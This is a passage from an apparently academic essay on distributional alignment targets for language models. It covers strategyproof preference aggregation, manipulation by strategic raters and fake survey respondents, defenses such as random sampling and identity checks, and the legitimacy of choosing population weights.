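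*Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) calls a rule group-strategyproof if, whenever a group misreports, at least one member fails to gain. Random dictatorship fails this test because every member of the group in the example gains. The underlying defect is that the rule uses only first choices. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) points out that even if everyone had a different first choice but the same second choice, that second choice would never win.

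Such a pact is hard to enforce if the survey is confidential. Each supporter of X does slightly better by secretly naming X, which moves a little probability from an answer worth 0.9 to one worth 1. If everybody does this, the pact fails and they are back at 0.40 and 0.35.

A coalition whose members make up 5 percent of the weight can move the target by a total variation distance of at most 0.05, whatever they report. They also can't raise their favorite above 5 percent by misreporting unless other people support it too.

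It isn't obvious that anyone should try to prevent these pacts. In the example, three-quarters of the people are better off, and Z's supporters lose nothing unless they liked X or Y better than C. But the target no longer describes public opinion, because the model would express C most of the time even though it is nobody's first choice.

Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, propose a voting method called MaxParC to encourage such compromises. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100, and a voter who rates an option at 30 approves it if fewer than 30 percent of voters don't. The organizer works out who approves what, draws one ballot at random, and picks whichever option approved on that ballot has the most approval overall. If X's and Y's supporters all rate C at 30, they all approve it, because only the 25 percent who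 prefer Z do not. C then wins 75 percent of the time, without anyone having to trust a secret promise.

In more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, Heitzig and Simmons found that voters' average satisfaction was 61 percent with MaxParC and 57 percent with a randomly drawn ballot. MaxParC also produced about 60 percent as much randomness (measured as entropy) as the random ballot. Less randomness is an advantage for a group that has to decide something, but a model meant to reproduce disagreement would lose some of that disagreement.

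### When people report mixtures

A developer could also ask each person what mixture of answers the model should give. Suppose seven of ten people want it to say yes 50 percent of the time, and three want 70 percent. The mean is 56 percent. If the three report 100 percent instead, the mean rises to 65 percent, which is much closer to the 70 percent they want.

The other seven can exaggerate too. If each of them reports about 28.6 percent, the mean returns to 50 percent, exactly what they want, and the three cannot exaggerate any further. The three then have no influence on the target, and the reports reveal little about what anyone thinks.

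The median stays at 50 percent whether the three report 70 or 100, because it depends only on how many reports lie on each side of it. But it can leave a minority with no influence even when everyone is honest. If three people want the model always to say yes and seven want it always to say no, the median is 0 percent, while the mean is 30 percent.

With three or more answers, the medians often don't add up to 100 percent. If three people each want the model to give a different answer 100 percent of the time, the median for every answer is zero. If they want the mixtures (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50), all three medians are 50, for a total of 150.

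Dividing the medians by their total makes them sum to 100 percent, but it lets a person gain by misreporting. Suppose three people want the percentages for three answers to be (40, 20, 40), (60, 40, 0) and (20, 40, 40). Every median is 40, so each answer ends up with 33.3 percent. If the first person instead reports (60, 0, 40), the medians become 60, 40 and 40, which rescale to 42.9, 28.6 and 28.6 percent. This result is closer to that person's true ideal, with the sum of the absolute differences falling from 26.7 to 22.9 points.

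Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) found a better fix in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, which studies how residents can divide a city budget. For two answers and $n$ people, they add $n+1$ made-up votes, called phantoms, at equal intervals from 0 to 100 percent and take the median of all the votes. If three of ten people want 100 percent and seven want 0, the median is 30 percent, which matches the share of people who want 100. They prove that, for two answers, no other continuous rule that treats people alike is both strategyproof and proportional in this sense.

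When there are more answers, the phantoms move. They all start at zero, which makes every median zero, and then rise in the same way for every answer until the medians add up to 100 percent.

Freeman and colleagues give an example with three people who want (0, 50, 50), (50, 50, 0) and (90, 0, 10). The ordinary medians are 50, 50 and 10, which add up to 110. When the four phantoms reach 0, 20, 40 and 60, the medians are 40, 40 and 20. The phantoms stop there because these add up to 100.

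Lying doesn't help the liar, although it can change where the phantoms stop. With the phantoms fixed, a lie could only push the medians away from what the liar wants. Moving the phantoms can then undo at most the harm the lie did. The proof assumes that people judge a mixture by the sum of its absolute differences from their ideal, which is twice the total variation distance.

The table compares the rules for ten people. In the first two columns of results, seven people want 50 percent yes and three want 70 percent. In the last column, three want 100 percent and seven want 0 percent.

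| Rule | Everyone honest | The three report 100% | Three want 100%, seven want 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 56% | 65% | 30% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Median with evenly spaced phantoms | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| One person's mixture, drawn at random | 50% or 70% | 50% or 100% | 0% or 100% |

In the last row, the three gain nothing by exaggerating, because if the draw picks one of them, the model uses a mixture that this person likes less than the 70 percent one.

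Freeman and colleagues prove that any proportional moving-phantom rule will sometimes choose a mixture when another would suit somebody better and nobody worse. Only one moving-phantom rule avoids this, and it is far from proportional. If 100 people want only A and 99 want only B, it gives everything to A. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) describes it as an open question whether moving phantoms cover all the reasonable truthful rules for three or more answers, so a better rule may exist.

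A developer can avoid most of this misreporting by asking each person for a single answer, since nobody can exaggerate an all-or-nothing vote. But asking for a mixture of answers is more useful when people are torn or have views about what a model in particular should say.

### Always giving the most popular answer

A developer may train a model on the full distribution and still have it always give its most likely answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when raters choose between two answers, standard training for maximum reward produces a model that always gives the majority's answer, even if the majority is very small. If raters split 501 to 499 and two people in the majority switch sides, the model goes from always giving one answer to always giving the other. In a model that answers in proportion to support, the same switch would change how often it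 gives each answer by 0.2 percentage points.

With only two answers, a majority rule still gives nobody a reason to lie about which one they prefer. With a third answer, some people can gain by lying. Suppose 480 people prefer X, 470 prefer Y and 50 prefer Z, and Z's supporters like Y better than X. A model that always gives the most popular answer would give X. If 11 of Z's supporters claimed to prefer Y, the model would always give Y, which they like better than X. Under proportional drawing, the same 11 people would only replace some of the Z answers with Y answers, which they like less.

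Many cases lie between these extremes. Language models have a setting called temperature, and lowering it makes likely answers more likely. If a model has learned a 55 to 45 split between two one-word answers, it gives the more popular one 55 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 60 percent at 0.5 and 88 percent at 0.1. Near an even split, a one-point shift in support for an answer changes how often the model gives it by about two points at 0.5 and ten points at 0.1. Protection against strategic answers therefore depends on the temperature the developer chooses as well as on the training target.

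Kim and colleagues propose two conditions for a rule. Let $w_k$ be the share of people whose first choice is answer $k$. The first, population-proportional alignment, requires the model to give answer $k$ with probability at least $\alpha w_k$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 1, the model must give each answer with probability exactly $w_k$.

The other condition, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can achieve by lying. Whatever rankings the supporters of answer $k$ report, the probability of their answer must satisfy

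$$\pi(k) \le \gamma_1 w_k + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 > 0, \quad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1$$

If $\gamma_1$ is 1 and $\gamma_2$ is 0, a group that makes up 10 percent of the population can never make the model give its preferred answer more than 10 percent of the time. If both are 0.5, the limit for the same group is 55 percent, which is little protection. Random dictatorship meets both conditions in their strictest form. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, fails even the weakest versions.

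Developers usually collect comparisons between pairs of answers, which don't always reveal people's first choices. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers in the order A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50, and half the people put A first. If instead half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, every pair still splits 50 to 50, but nobody puts A first. A developer who has only the comparisons can't tell these populations apart, and so can't know whether A should get half of the target or none of it.

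Kim and colleagues work around this by calculating which first-choice shares are consistent with the comparisons, then choosing a model that stays close to all of them. This method guarantees only weaker versions of their conditions. Asking people for their first choice is simpler when the list of possible answers is short.

### Strategic raters in training on comparisons

Standard training pools all the raters' comparisons and fits a single model to them. Some methods designed for raters who disagree instead estimate how much each rater cares about various features of an answer, then maximize the average. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a rater can exploit these methods.

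In one of their examples, one rater cares only about one feature, such as brevity, and another cares only about a second, such as politeness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on politeness. If both raters are honest, the model chooses A, which is worth 0.5 to each. If the first rater pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like brevity, the model chooses B, which raises the first rater's value to 0.75 and lowers the second's to 0.

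The damage can be much worse. In another example, all the raters but one value answer A, and the last rater gets a tiny benefit from B. B also has a lot of a feature that nobody cares about. When the last rater claims to care intensely about that feature, the model switches to B, which is almost worthless to everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

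This worst case depends on one rater being able to report a preference as strong as all the others' combined. A distributional target prevents this because each person contributes one answer with a fixed weight.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof training method can in the worst case achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible total value. Under random dictatorship, for example, if 100 people have 100 different favorites and share a second choice they like almost as much, each of them gets their favorite 1 percent of the time, while the shared second choice would have satisfied everybody. Real disagreements are rarely that extreme, so the usual loss is probably much smaller.

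The paper's remedy replaces the average with a median. It estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature and how uncertain that estimate is. It then takes the median weight for each feature and picks the model that does best under the most pessimistic estimates. Raters may still gain a little by lying, because the estimates are imperfect, but the possible gain shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons.

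The remedy needs a lot of data. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the loss in average value is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

if the comparisons cover the relevant answers well. To keep the second term constant when the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons, which means eight times as many in total.

It also assumes that each of a model's features can change independently, so that making the model more cautious, for example, never makes it less helpful. Many real disputes are about such trade-offs. A median can also leave a minority with no influence at all, which defeats the purpose of a distributional target.

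In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine how averaging people's preferences affects minorities. They start from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should save. Other researchers had proposed describing each person's preferences as a list of numbers, averaging the lists, and having the car follow the average.

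Feffer and colleagues simplify this to a majority and a minority. The members of each group share the same preferences, represented as an arrow, and the wider the angle between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree. Even when everyone is honest, averaging gives the minority less than its share of the disputed cases, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more often. By their formula, a minority of 30 percent wins about 28 percent of disputes when the angle is 60 degrees, 26 percent at 90 degrees and only 13 percent at 150 degrees.

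If both groups report strategically, the majority can cancel out the minority's reports, much as the seven people did by reporting 28.6 percent. Whenever the game has a stable outcome in which neither group randomizes its reports, the majority wins every dispute. There is no such outcome if the groups are similar in size and almost completely opposed. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members don't have to coordinate, as long as they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average.

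Taking the median of people's reports for each number removes the incentive to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship, which adopts the report of one person picked at random, gives a minority a chance of deciding exactly equal to its share of the group. Feffer and colleagues hesitate to recommend it for something as serious as the ethics of self-driving cars because it leaves so much to chance.

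In a newer paper, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) make random dictatorship look more practical. They study models that choose between two options in each of many situations, and they summarize a model by its average effect on each person's welfare. They prove that a single model, choosing with suitable probabilities, can have the same expected effects as drawing a person at random and deploying that person's ideal model, so the developer can get those effects without putting a randomly chosen person in charge.

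Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that voting separately on each decision is strategyproof if the developer records only which option a person prefers and not how strongly. People then can't exaggerate the strength of their preferences, as Kleine Buening and colleagues had them do. The obstacle that Kim and colleagues found doesn't arise either, because a comparison between the only two options reveals a person's first choice. But the results assume that the developer already knows people's preferences and that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of measurable features.

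### Fake respondents

All these results assume a fixed list of participants. Suppose a group has five members among 100 participants and adds ten fake ones who answer the same way. The group then makes up 15 of 110 participants, or 13.6 percent. A model that answers in proportion to support will give the group's answer 13.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

Strategyproofness doesn't protect against fake respondents, because it doesn't limit how many a group can invent. Any rule that gives every respondent equal influence gives 15 respondents more influence than five. In the example with seven people who want 50 percent and three who want 70, adding five fake respondents who report 70 moves the median from 50 to 70.

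If the model always gives the most popular answer, fake respondents are most valuable when the race is close and worthless when it is lopsided. Under proportional drawing, adding ten fakes to 100 real people moves the target by at most about 9 points, but it always moves the target a little if other people disagree with them. An attacker therefore has some reason to add fakes on every question, including those where they couldn't change the most popular answer.

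Weighting respondents by demographic group, or post-stratification, can make a small attack more effective. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the population but only 20 of 1,000 respondents, so each of the 20 gets extra weight. Ten fakes who claim to belong to the group would control a third of its weight, or 3.3 percent of the target, compared with 1 percent if the pollster used no weights. The weighting also limits the attack, because fakes in that group can't control more than 10 percent of the target, however many there are. An attacker who knows the weights can get around this limit by spreading the fakes over many groups.

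Language models have made it cheap to fake survey responses convincingly. The political scientist Sean Westwood reported in 2025 that an AI program he built to fill in online surveys passed 99.8 percent of the checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents. The program could keep up a consistent persona and adjust its answers to serve a chosen political goal. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such responses, at about five cents each, would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

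The number is so small because those polls were nearly tied. In a survey of 1,000 people, 52 extra responses make up about 5 percent of the total, so they could shift a distributional target by at most 5 points. But at that price, an attacker could probably afford 5,000 responses.

Open consultations are even easier to flood. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received about 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million comments in favor of repeal, many using real people's names without their consent. One college student had submitted about 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

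The two campaigns partly offset each other in number, but the comments still didn't represent the public's views. A developer who had trained a model on them would have given about four-fifths of the weight to comments filed under invented names or the names of people who hadn't written them.

### Changing society instead of the answers

A group can also change what people believe, or who is there to be asked. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, defines manipulation as any action that changes society's combined values in a direction the actor prefers. He sorts such actions by whether they affect who has standing, how people's values are measured, or how those values are combined.

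Some of these actions are available to the designer, who can leave out opponents or write loaded questions. Others are open to anyone with enough power. A government can frighten a minority away from taking part, forcibly assimilate it, or encourage births among its own supporters. In the most extreme case, if a state's rival has built a powerful AI system to follow the values of everyone alive, the state could kill the rival's population, and the system would then follow the survivors' values. Baum notes that past violence already has a similar effect, since without genocide Indigenous peoples would probably make up far more of the Americas' population today.

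A survey can't detect any of this, because the people who remain answer honestly. If a propaganda campaign changes the minds of 5 percent of a population, the target moves as far as if the same people had lied.

Baum also considers giving AI systems standing, which would let their owner make copies until they outnumbered everyone else. With 8 billion people and 8 billion copies, all counted equally, the copies' values would make up half of the target. An attack on the software could also change the values of every copy at once. Baum suggests that this vulnerability might be a reason to deny AI systems standing.

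Baum's definition also includes actions that most people would praise. Teaching ethics changes people's values, and the campaign for women's suffrage changed who could vote. A ban on every attempt to influence the target would therefore forbid ordinary argument. Somebody has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and he argues that a survey of society's values can't settle this, because the decision affects what the survey will find.

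A proportional target weakens the motive for extreme measures in close disputes, because removing a few opponents no longer reverses the outcome. Some motive remains, since a group's share still grows with every opponent it removes.

### Defenses and whom they exclude

The best defense against volunteers who arrive in bulk is to invite people at random from a list that the attackers don't control, such as a population register or a list of addresses. Creating extra online accounts then doesn't raise anyone's chance of being invited. If an organized group makes up 5 percent of the population, it will get about 50 of 1,000 invitations, and rarely more than 65.

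The group can still gain if its members accept invitations more often than other people. If 60 percent of its members accept and only 20 percent of everybody else does, the group makes up 13.6 percent of respondents, the same share it would have had with the ten fake members. Following up with people who don't answer reduces this advantage. An invitation also doesn't ensure that the invited person writes the answers, since they can hand the survey to a chatbot. In-person interviews prevent that but cost much more.

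Random invitation excludes anyone missing from the list used for the draw, such as homeless people, undocumented migrants and, in surveys of private households, people in prisons and care homes. It also turns away people who care deeply about the question but were not drawn. Their values still count in the sense that the sample is meant to represent them, but they may not see it that way.

Identity checks let a developer keep a consultation open to everyone while limiting each person to one response. They would have stopped most of the comments filed under invented names in the net neutrality proceeding. A check has to involve more than a name and address, because many of the other fake comments used the names and addresses of real people. Checks can't stop a campaign from paying real people for their answers, or a government from issuing false documents.

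Requiring official ID would exclude the roughly 800 million people who, according to the World Bank, have none. Most of them live in poorer countries that surveys already cover badly. Identity checks also deter people who have reason to hide their opinions. A gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality may answer an anonymous survey honestly but avoid one that asks for his passport. Having one organization confirm identities and another collect the answers reduces the risk to him, but he still has to trust both.

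Capping a group's influence works even when some of its members are fake. A developer could decide, for example, that respondents who arrive through the same campaign will never make up more than 10 percent of the target. That would limit the damage from large numbers of fake respondents, but it would also cut a genuine movement with 30 percent support to a third of its proper weight. Attackers can avoid the cap by posing as several unrelated groups, which is harder for an honest organization that recruits in public.

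The limit Kim and colleagues propose doesn't penalize large groups in this way, because it rises with a group's share of the population. But the developer has to know that share, and fake respondents falsify it. The developer therefore needs an independent source for group sizes, such as a census. Censuses count people by age, sex and place, and sometimes by religion or ethnicity, but not by opinions about what an AI model should say.

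For a target that uses one answer per person, inviting people at random and following up persistently probably protects best against organized misreporting while excluding the fewest people. Identity checks make more sense for an open consultation, where the organizer has no list of people to sample from. In either case, a developer can still use open comments to find arguments and questions that the survey missed, without counting how many people sent them.

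## Whether choosing the weights brings back the legitimacy problem of a point target

Somebody has to run the defenses against manipulation. Whoever runs a consultation decides whom to invite, whose identity to check and how much one campaign may count, on top of choosing the population and the weights. This has led some people to doubt that a distributional target avoids the problem with a point target. Their argument has five steps:

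1. A point target is objectionable because a few people impose their answers to contested moral questions on everyone the model affects.
2. A distributional target requires somebody to choose a reference population and weights.
3. People disagree about the right population and weights, just as they disagree about the moral questions.
4. A few people make that choice too.
5. A distributional target is therefore objectionable for the same reason as a point target.

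Choosing the weights can give the chooser a lot of power over the target. If 20 percent of one group and 70 percent of another support a policy, the chooser can set the target's level of support anywhere from 20 to 70 percent by shifting weight between them. Giving one group all the weight makes the target match that group's opinions alone. Across the 25 countries that Pew surveyed, the share of adults who called homosexuality morally unacceptable ranged from 5 to 96 percent, so a chooser free to set any weights could put the combined share anywhere in that range. If each group is a single person, giving one person all the weight turns the distributional target back into a point target.

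However, one set of weights normally applies to every question. A designer who gives one person all the weight because of that person's view of euthanasia also gets that person's views on taxes and religion. With 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the designer of a point target makes 1,000 choices, while the designer of a distributional target with 20 groups picks only 19 numbers, since the weights must sum to one. The argument is therefore stronger against a designer who can change the weights from question to question, as giving experts extra weight in their own fields would require.

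### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum (2020) makes a broader version of the argument in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, which considers proposals for AI systems that act on the combined ethical views of society. He argues that society has no single combined view for a system to discover, and that the result depends on three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). In a distributional target, standing determines the reference population, measurement produces each group's answers, and aggregation sets the weights.

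Measurement can matter as much as the weights. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains compared with present ones. The discount rates ranged from −6 percent, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. Much of the variation seems to come from how the studies measured preferences. Baum also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her opinion of how she should drive will save energy. Arguably, either method records her real view.

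Designers can also set weights without meaning to. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, so the people who wrote to it most had the most influence, and it soon repeated their obscenities. Giving each user equal weight might have worked better.

A designer can't leave these decisions to the AI system, because the system needs to know whose views to collect and how to combine them before it can work out what society thinks. Baum concludes that designers can't avoid making ethical decisions by turning to society's views. He is more sympathetic to designers who use society's views because they think it unfair to impose their own values on everyone else. These designers do impose less, but they still have to justify their decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation separately.

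Some people instead defend using society's views by arguing that crowds make better decisions than individuals. Baum replies that this argument requires a standard for "better", and that taking the standard from the crowd's own views would be circular.

In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) make a similar criticism of distributional targets in particular. They ask whether the relevant population is the world's users, a local community, experts in a field or historically marginalized groups, and argue that answering this requires policy choices as well as statistics.

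### The boundary problem

A developer who tried to avoid these choices by holding a vote on the population and the weights would still have to choose who may vote. This is the boundary problem mentioned at the start, and a further vote to settle it would need an electorate of its own. The political theorist Frederick Whelan set out the problem in 1983 and concluded that democratic theory cannot settle disputes about who belongs to a self-governing group, because every democratic procedure assumes that the group already exists. Robert Goodin later called it the problem of "constituting the demos", the demos being the people who are to govern themselves.

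Arrhenius uses Stockholm's referendum on charging drivers to enter the city as an example in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. Only city residents could vote in it, although many people from the suburbs regularly drove in. The boundary probably affected the result, because city residents narrowly approved the charge, while most voters in the suburbs that held their own referendums opposed it. A vote on whether to include the commuters would have raised the same question about who could vote.

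Voting on weights has the same difficulty, because the result can confirm whichever rule the organizers used to count the votes. In the earlier example of three countries with 1,400 million, 330 million and 10 million people, suppose everyone votes for the rule that gives their own country more weight. The largest country gains from counting people equally, and the other two gain from counting countries equally. If each person has one vote, about 80 percent vote to count people equally. If each country has one vote, two of the three vote to count countries equally.

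Goodin's answer was to include everyone a decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. That would support using all living people as the reference population, but many people reject the principle.

Arrhenius thinks Whelan's conclusion is too pessimistic because Whelan confuses democracy as a method for making decisions with democracy as an ideal. A method doesn't have to justify its own electorate. A utilitarian, for instance, can say that the right electorate is the one whose decisions would produce the most well-being. For people who value democracy as an ideal, Arrhenius suggests the all-affected principle discussed earlier.

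Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, illustrates the principle with an American referendum on where to test nuclear weapons. Testing over Nevada would harm only Americans, while testing beside the Mexican border would, because of the wind, harm only Mexicans. American voters would choose the border site. If existing national borders determine who should vote, there is nothing undemocratic about that choice, and Arrhenius takes this as a reason to reject existing borders as the standard.

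Whelan objected that the principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius agrees that nobody could run a government that way but thinks the principle can still help people judge which workable electorate is better. That is a good reply to the claim that the boundary problem has no answer. But it doesn't give a developer a neutral procedure, because people still have to argue about which ideal is right and who counts as affected.

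### Whether any choice of weights could be legitimate

The argument could support the strong conclusion that no choice of weights can be legitimate, or the weaker one that choosing weights requires the same kind of justification as choosing the values.

Ordinary elections are a good test of the strong conclusion, because the first electorates were not chosen by a vote of the right people. In the United States and elsewhere, men voted to give women the vote, and no earlier vote of men and women together had authorized the men to decide. If a choice is legitimate only when a legitimate vote has authorized the person making it, no elected government has ever been legitimate. Most people think some elected governments are legitimate, so they have to reject this requirement.

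A few philosophers accept that no government is legitimate, but that view isn't an objection to distributional targets in particular, since it also applies to point targets and government regulation of AI. A developer who refuses to choose a reference population doesn't avoid the problem either, because the model will still fit some countries' values better than others'.

Elections also have advantages over a developer's choice of weights. Women without a vote could campaign for one, and courts and later legislatures can correct an unfair electorate. Voters can remove a government they dislike. People who object to a developer's weights can usually only complain or switch to another model, and people who don't use the model can't even switch. So although the comparison with elections defeats the strong conclusion, it doesn't show that any particular developer's weights are legitimate.

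### Whether the discretion is smaller and more visible

One reply to the weak conclusion is that a developer has less discretion in choosing weights than in choosing values, and that outsiders can more easily see how the developer has used that discretion.

The claim about size is mostly right, because weights can't move the target by more than the largest difference between groups. In practice the change is often much smaller, since few people would defend giving one country all the weight. On homosexuality, switching between weighting countries equally and weighting people equally moved the target by 16 points, but it would have reversed a point target set by the majority view.

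This limit applies only to the weights. A developer can also change the target by leaving out a large country, rewording the questions or choosing who rates which response, and so has much more discretion than it would from choosing the weights alone.

The claim about visibility is weaker. If a developer publishes the weights and each group's answers, anyone can calculate what the target would be under different weights. But developers can publish point targets too, and Anthropic and OpenAI already publish the principles they want their models to follow. A reader can understand a sentence about how a model should discuss euthanasia more easily than a table of 200 weights, whose effect depends on survey data for every country.

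Kevin Baum (Steingrüber's co-author) and Slavkovik argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025) that combining people's views "merely relocates" the moral decisions, often in a way that is hard to see. Distributional targets can therefore be more transparent than point targets only if the developer publishes enough for others to check them.

The weak conclusion still holds despite this reply, but the weights need more justification when they affect the target more. In Pew's survey, weighting every country equally gives nearly the same target on extramarital affairs as weighting every person equally, so a developer could reasonably pick either rule with little argument. The choice changes the target on drinking alcohol a lot, so there the developer owes people a much better explanation.

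The developer also has to defend a claim about how much each person's values count, rather than about which values are right. Someone who thinks euthanasia is wrong and someone who thinks it is a right may both accept that a Nigerian should count as much as a Canadian. If they do, the developer can justify the target to both of them without settling whether euthanasia is wrong. This is an advantage over a point target, but the disagreements described earlier about countries, experts and future people limit it.

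### What a developer has to defend

A related problem arises when people ask a model to invent a character. *Who Should Be Generated* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) asked each of six recent language models 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77 and 100 percent of the characters were women. Whether that is too many depends on the target. The target could be women's share of current American chief executives (33.0 percent), their share of American residents (49.8 percent), or an equal split between men and women (50.0 percent). It is also possible that no target applies.

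Zheng and colleagues argue that accurate statistics can't settle which figure should be the target. They list four things that an evaluator must specify and defend before using a population statistic as a standard. The table gives their answers for invented characters and the corresponding questions for a value target.

| What to defend | Answer for invented characters | Question for a value target |
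|---|---|---|
| What the shares describe, and for what use | Characters that a model invents when a prompt names only a role and a place | Which of the model's answers should match public opinion, and in what uses? |
| Whose inclusion matters, and why | Residents of the named place | Users, citizens, or everyone the model affects? |
| How to divide the weight | Equally among residents | Equally among people, equally among countries, or with more for experts? |
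| How to turn this into numbers | Official population figures | Which survey, and what about people who don't answer? |

They reject the 33.0 percent figure for this use because the current share of women among chief executives results partly from unequal education, barriers to promotion and discrimination. Using it would make matching the existing workforce the goal. That goal makes sense for simulating the labor market, but an evaluator would have to state and defend it.

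They also prefer counting residents equally to counting categories equally, because equal categories have the group-splitting problem described earlier. The two rules give nearly the same target for gender but can give very different targets for religion. If 90 percent of a country's people share one religion and the evaluator uses five categories, counting categories equally gives that religion 20 percent, which puts the target at a total variation distance of 0.7 from the population.

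Zheng and colleagues tested how much this matters on 51,840 characters from the six models, covering 12 places and six roles. They compared the characters' race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation with each target using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1. The overall divergence from the population targets ranged from 0.508 to 0.606 across the models. Comparing the same characters with equal categories instead changed the divergence for a given attribute, place, role and format by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model.

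The models' overall scores changed much less, by 0.041 to 0.070, because the individual changes went in both directions. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max, the two models furthest from the population targets, traded places in the ranking. The choice of target therefore had a large effect on judgments about particular cases but a small one on which model looked best overall.

These results come from prompts that told the models to state each character's demographic traits. They also concern who people are, not what they believe. That difference matters when applying the framework to values, because a person's religion is no reason to think they couldn't be a chief executive, but a view can be harmful enough that a developer shouldn't have a model express it. Someone building a value target therefore has to defend limits on the answers as well as the four choices in the table.

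Zheng and colleagues present their target as a set of assumptions that others can challenge one at a time, and they don't claim it is the only justified one. They also say that a model's distance from a defended target shows unfairness only if people accept further premises about what fairness requires. A developer who followed this approach would still face disagreement about the weights, but critics would know which assumption to challenge.

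### Rules that would choose themselves

One proposed way to avoid an endless series of votes is to find a voting rule that people would choose by using that same rule. The economist Semih Koray studied this idea in 2000, using a model in which people rank voting rules by the outcomes those rules would produce. A rule passes his test if it picks itself from any list of rules that includes it. Koray proved that, with three or more options, dictatorship is the only rule that passes among those that treat all options alike and respect unanimous preferences. Dictatorship passes because the dictator prefers a rule that gives the dictator's favorite outcome.

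The theorem covers rules that pick one option with certainty, so it doesn't apply directly to a rule that draws at random. But a rule that draws one person to decide doesn't reliably choose itself either. In the three-country example, the person drawn has about an 80 percent chance of choosing to count people equally and about a 20 percent chance of choosing to count countries equally.

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, use an easier test. They call a voting rule self-stable if, under that rule, too few people would vote to replace it. California's arrangement for certain school funding measures failed a similar test. The measures needed a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4 percent of voters voted to lower it to 55 percent.

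Barbera and Jackson prove that some societies have no self-stable rule if they use the same rule for ordinary decisions and for changing the rule. If a society can require a different majority for changing the rule, it always has at least one self-stable pair of rules.

Barbera and Jackson's work doesn't help much in choosing weights, because it assumes a fixed group of voters with equal votes. They also say plainly that they aren't trying to identify which constitutions are better. If a change requires everyone's consent, one satisfied person can keep a bad rule in place forever. Similarly, the US Constitution forbids removing a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. The arrangement is therefore very stable, but that gives someone who thinks Californians deserve more influence no reason to consider it fairer.

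### Hypothetical agreement

Another approach is to choose the weights people would accept if they didn't know their own position. The philosopher John Rawls called this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Someone who doesn't know whether they are Icelandic or Indian can't favor either country out of self-interest.

The answer depends on who is behind the veil. In the three-country example, suppose someone has an equal chance of being any person and wants a target close to opinion in their own country. By the distances given earlier, they do better if people count equally. If they instead have an equal chance of representing any of the three countries, their expected total variation distance from the target is 0.34 if people count equally and 0.24 if countries do, so they prefer to count countries equally. The thought experiment was supposed to settle whether people or countries matter, but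 whoever sets it up has to decide that first.

Other versions are based on what people would want if they were better informed and had thought more carefully. Baum points out that a designer must then decide whether people reflect alone or in groups, and when they stop. Groups can pressure members to conform, and long reflection doesn't always lead to better conclusions. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful argument that having children is wrong and that humanity should die out.

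Asking what people would hypothetically agree to can still expose a biased argument. If a developer's reasons for weighting Americans heavily would convince only someone who already knew they were American, that counts against those weights. But nobody has actually agreed to the weights, and the developer usually decides what the imagined people would accept.

### Randomly selected assemblies

A real assembly avoids that last difficulty. A developer could select people by lot, have them hear arguments for different weights, and commit to using the weights they choose. The members would have no stake in the company and, unlike volunteers, would not have joined because they already cared about the result.

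The lottery itself needs a population and weights, which the organizer must choose before the members meet. Giving everyone in the world an equal chance of selection counts people equally, and about a third of the members will then come from India and China. Inviting two people from each country counts countries equally. Members might support whichever rule favors their own country, as the voters did in the example. Discussion could change their minds, but the result would still depend on who was selected.

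A small assembly's majority may also differ from the population's by chance. If 55 percent of the population would favor one set of weights after discussion, a random assembly of 100 would have a majority for the other side about 13 percent of the time. With 1,000 members, the risk falls below 0.1 percent, but 1,000 people can't easily deliberate together.

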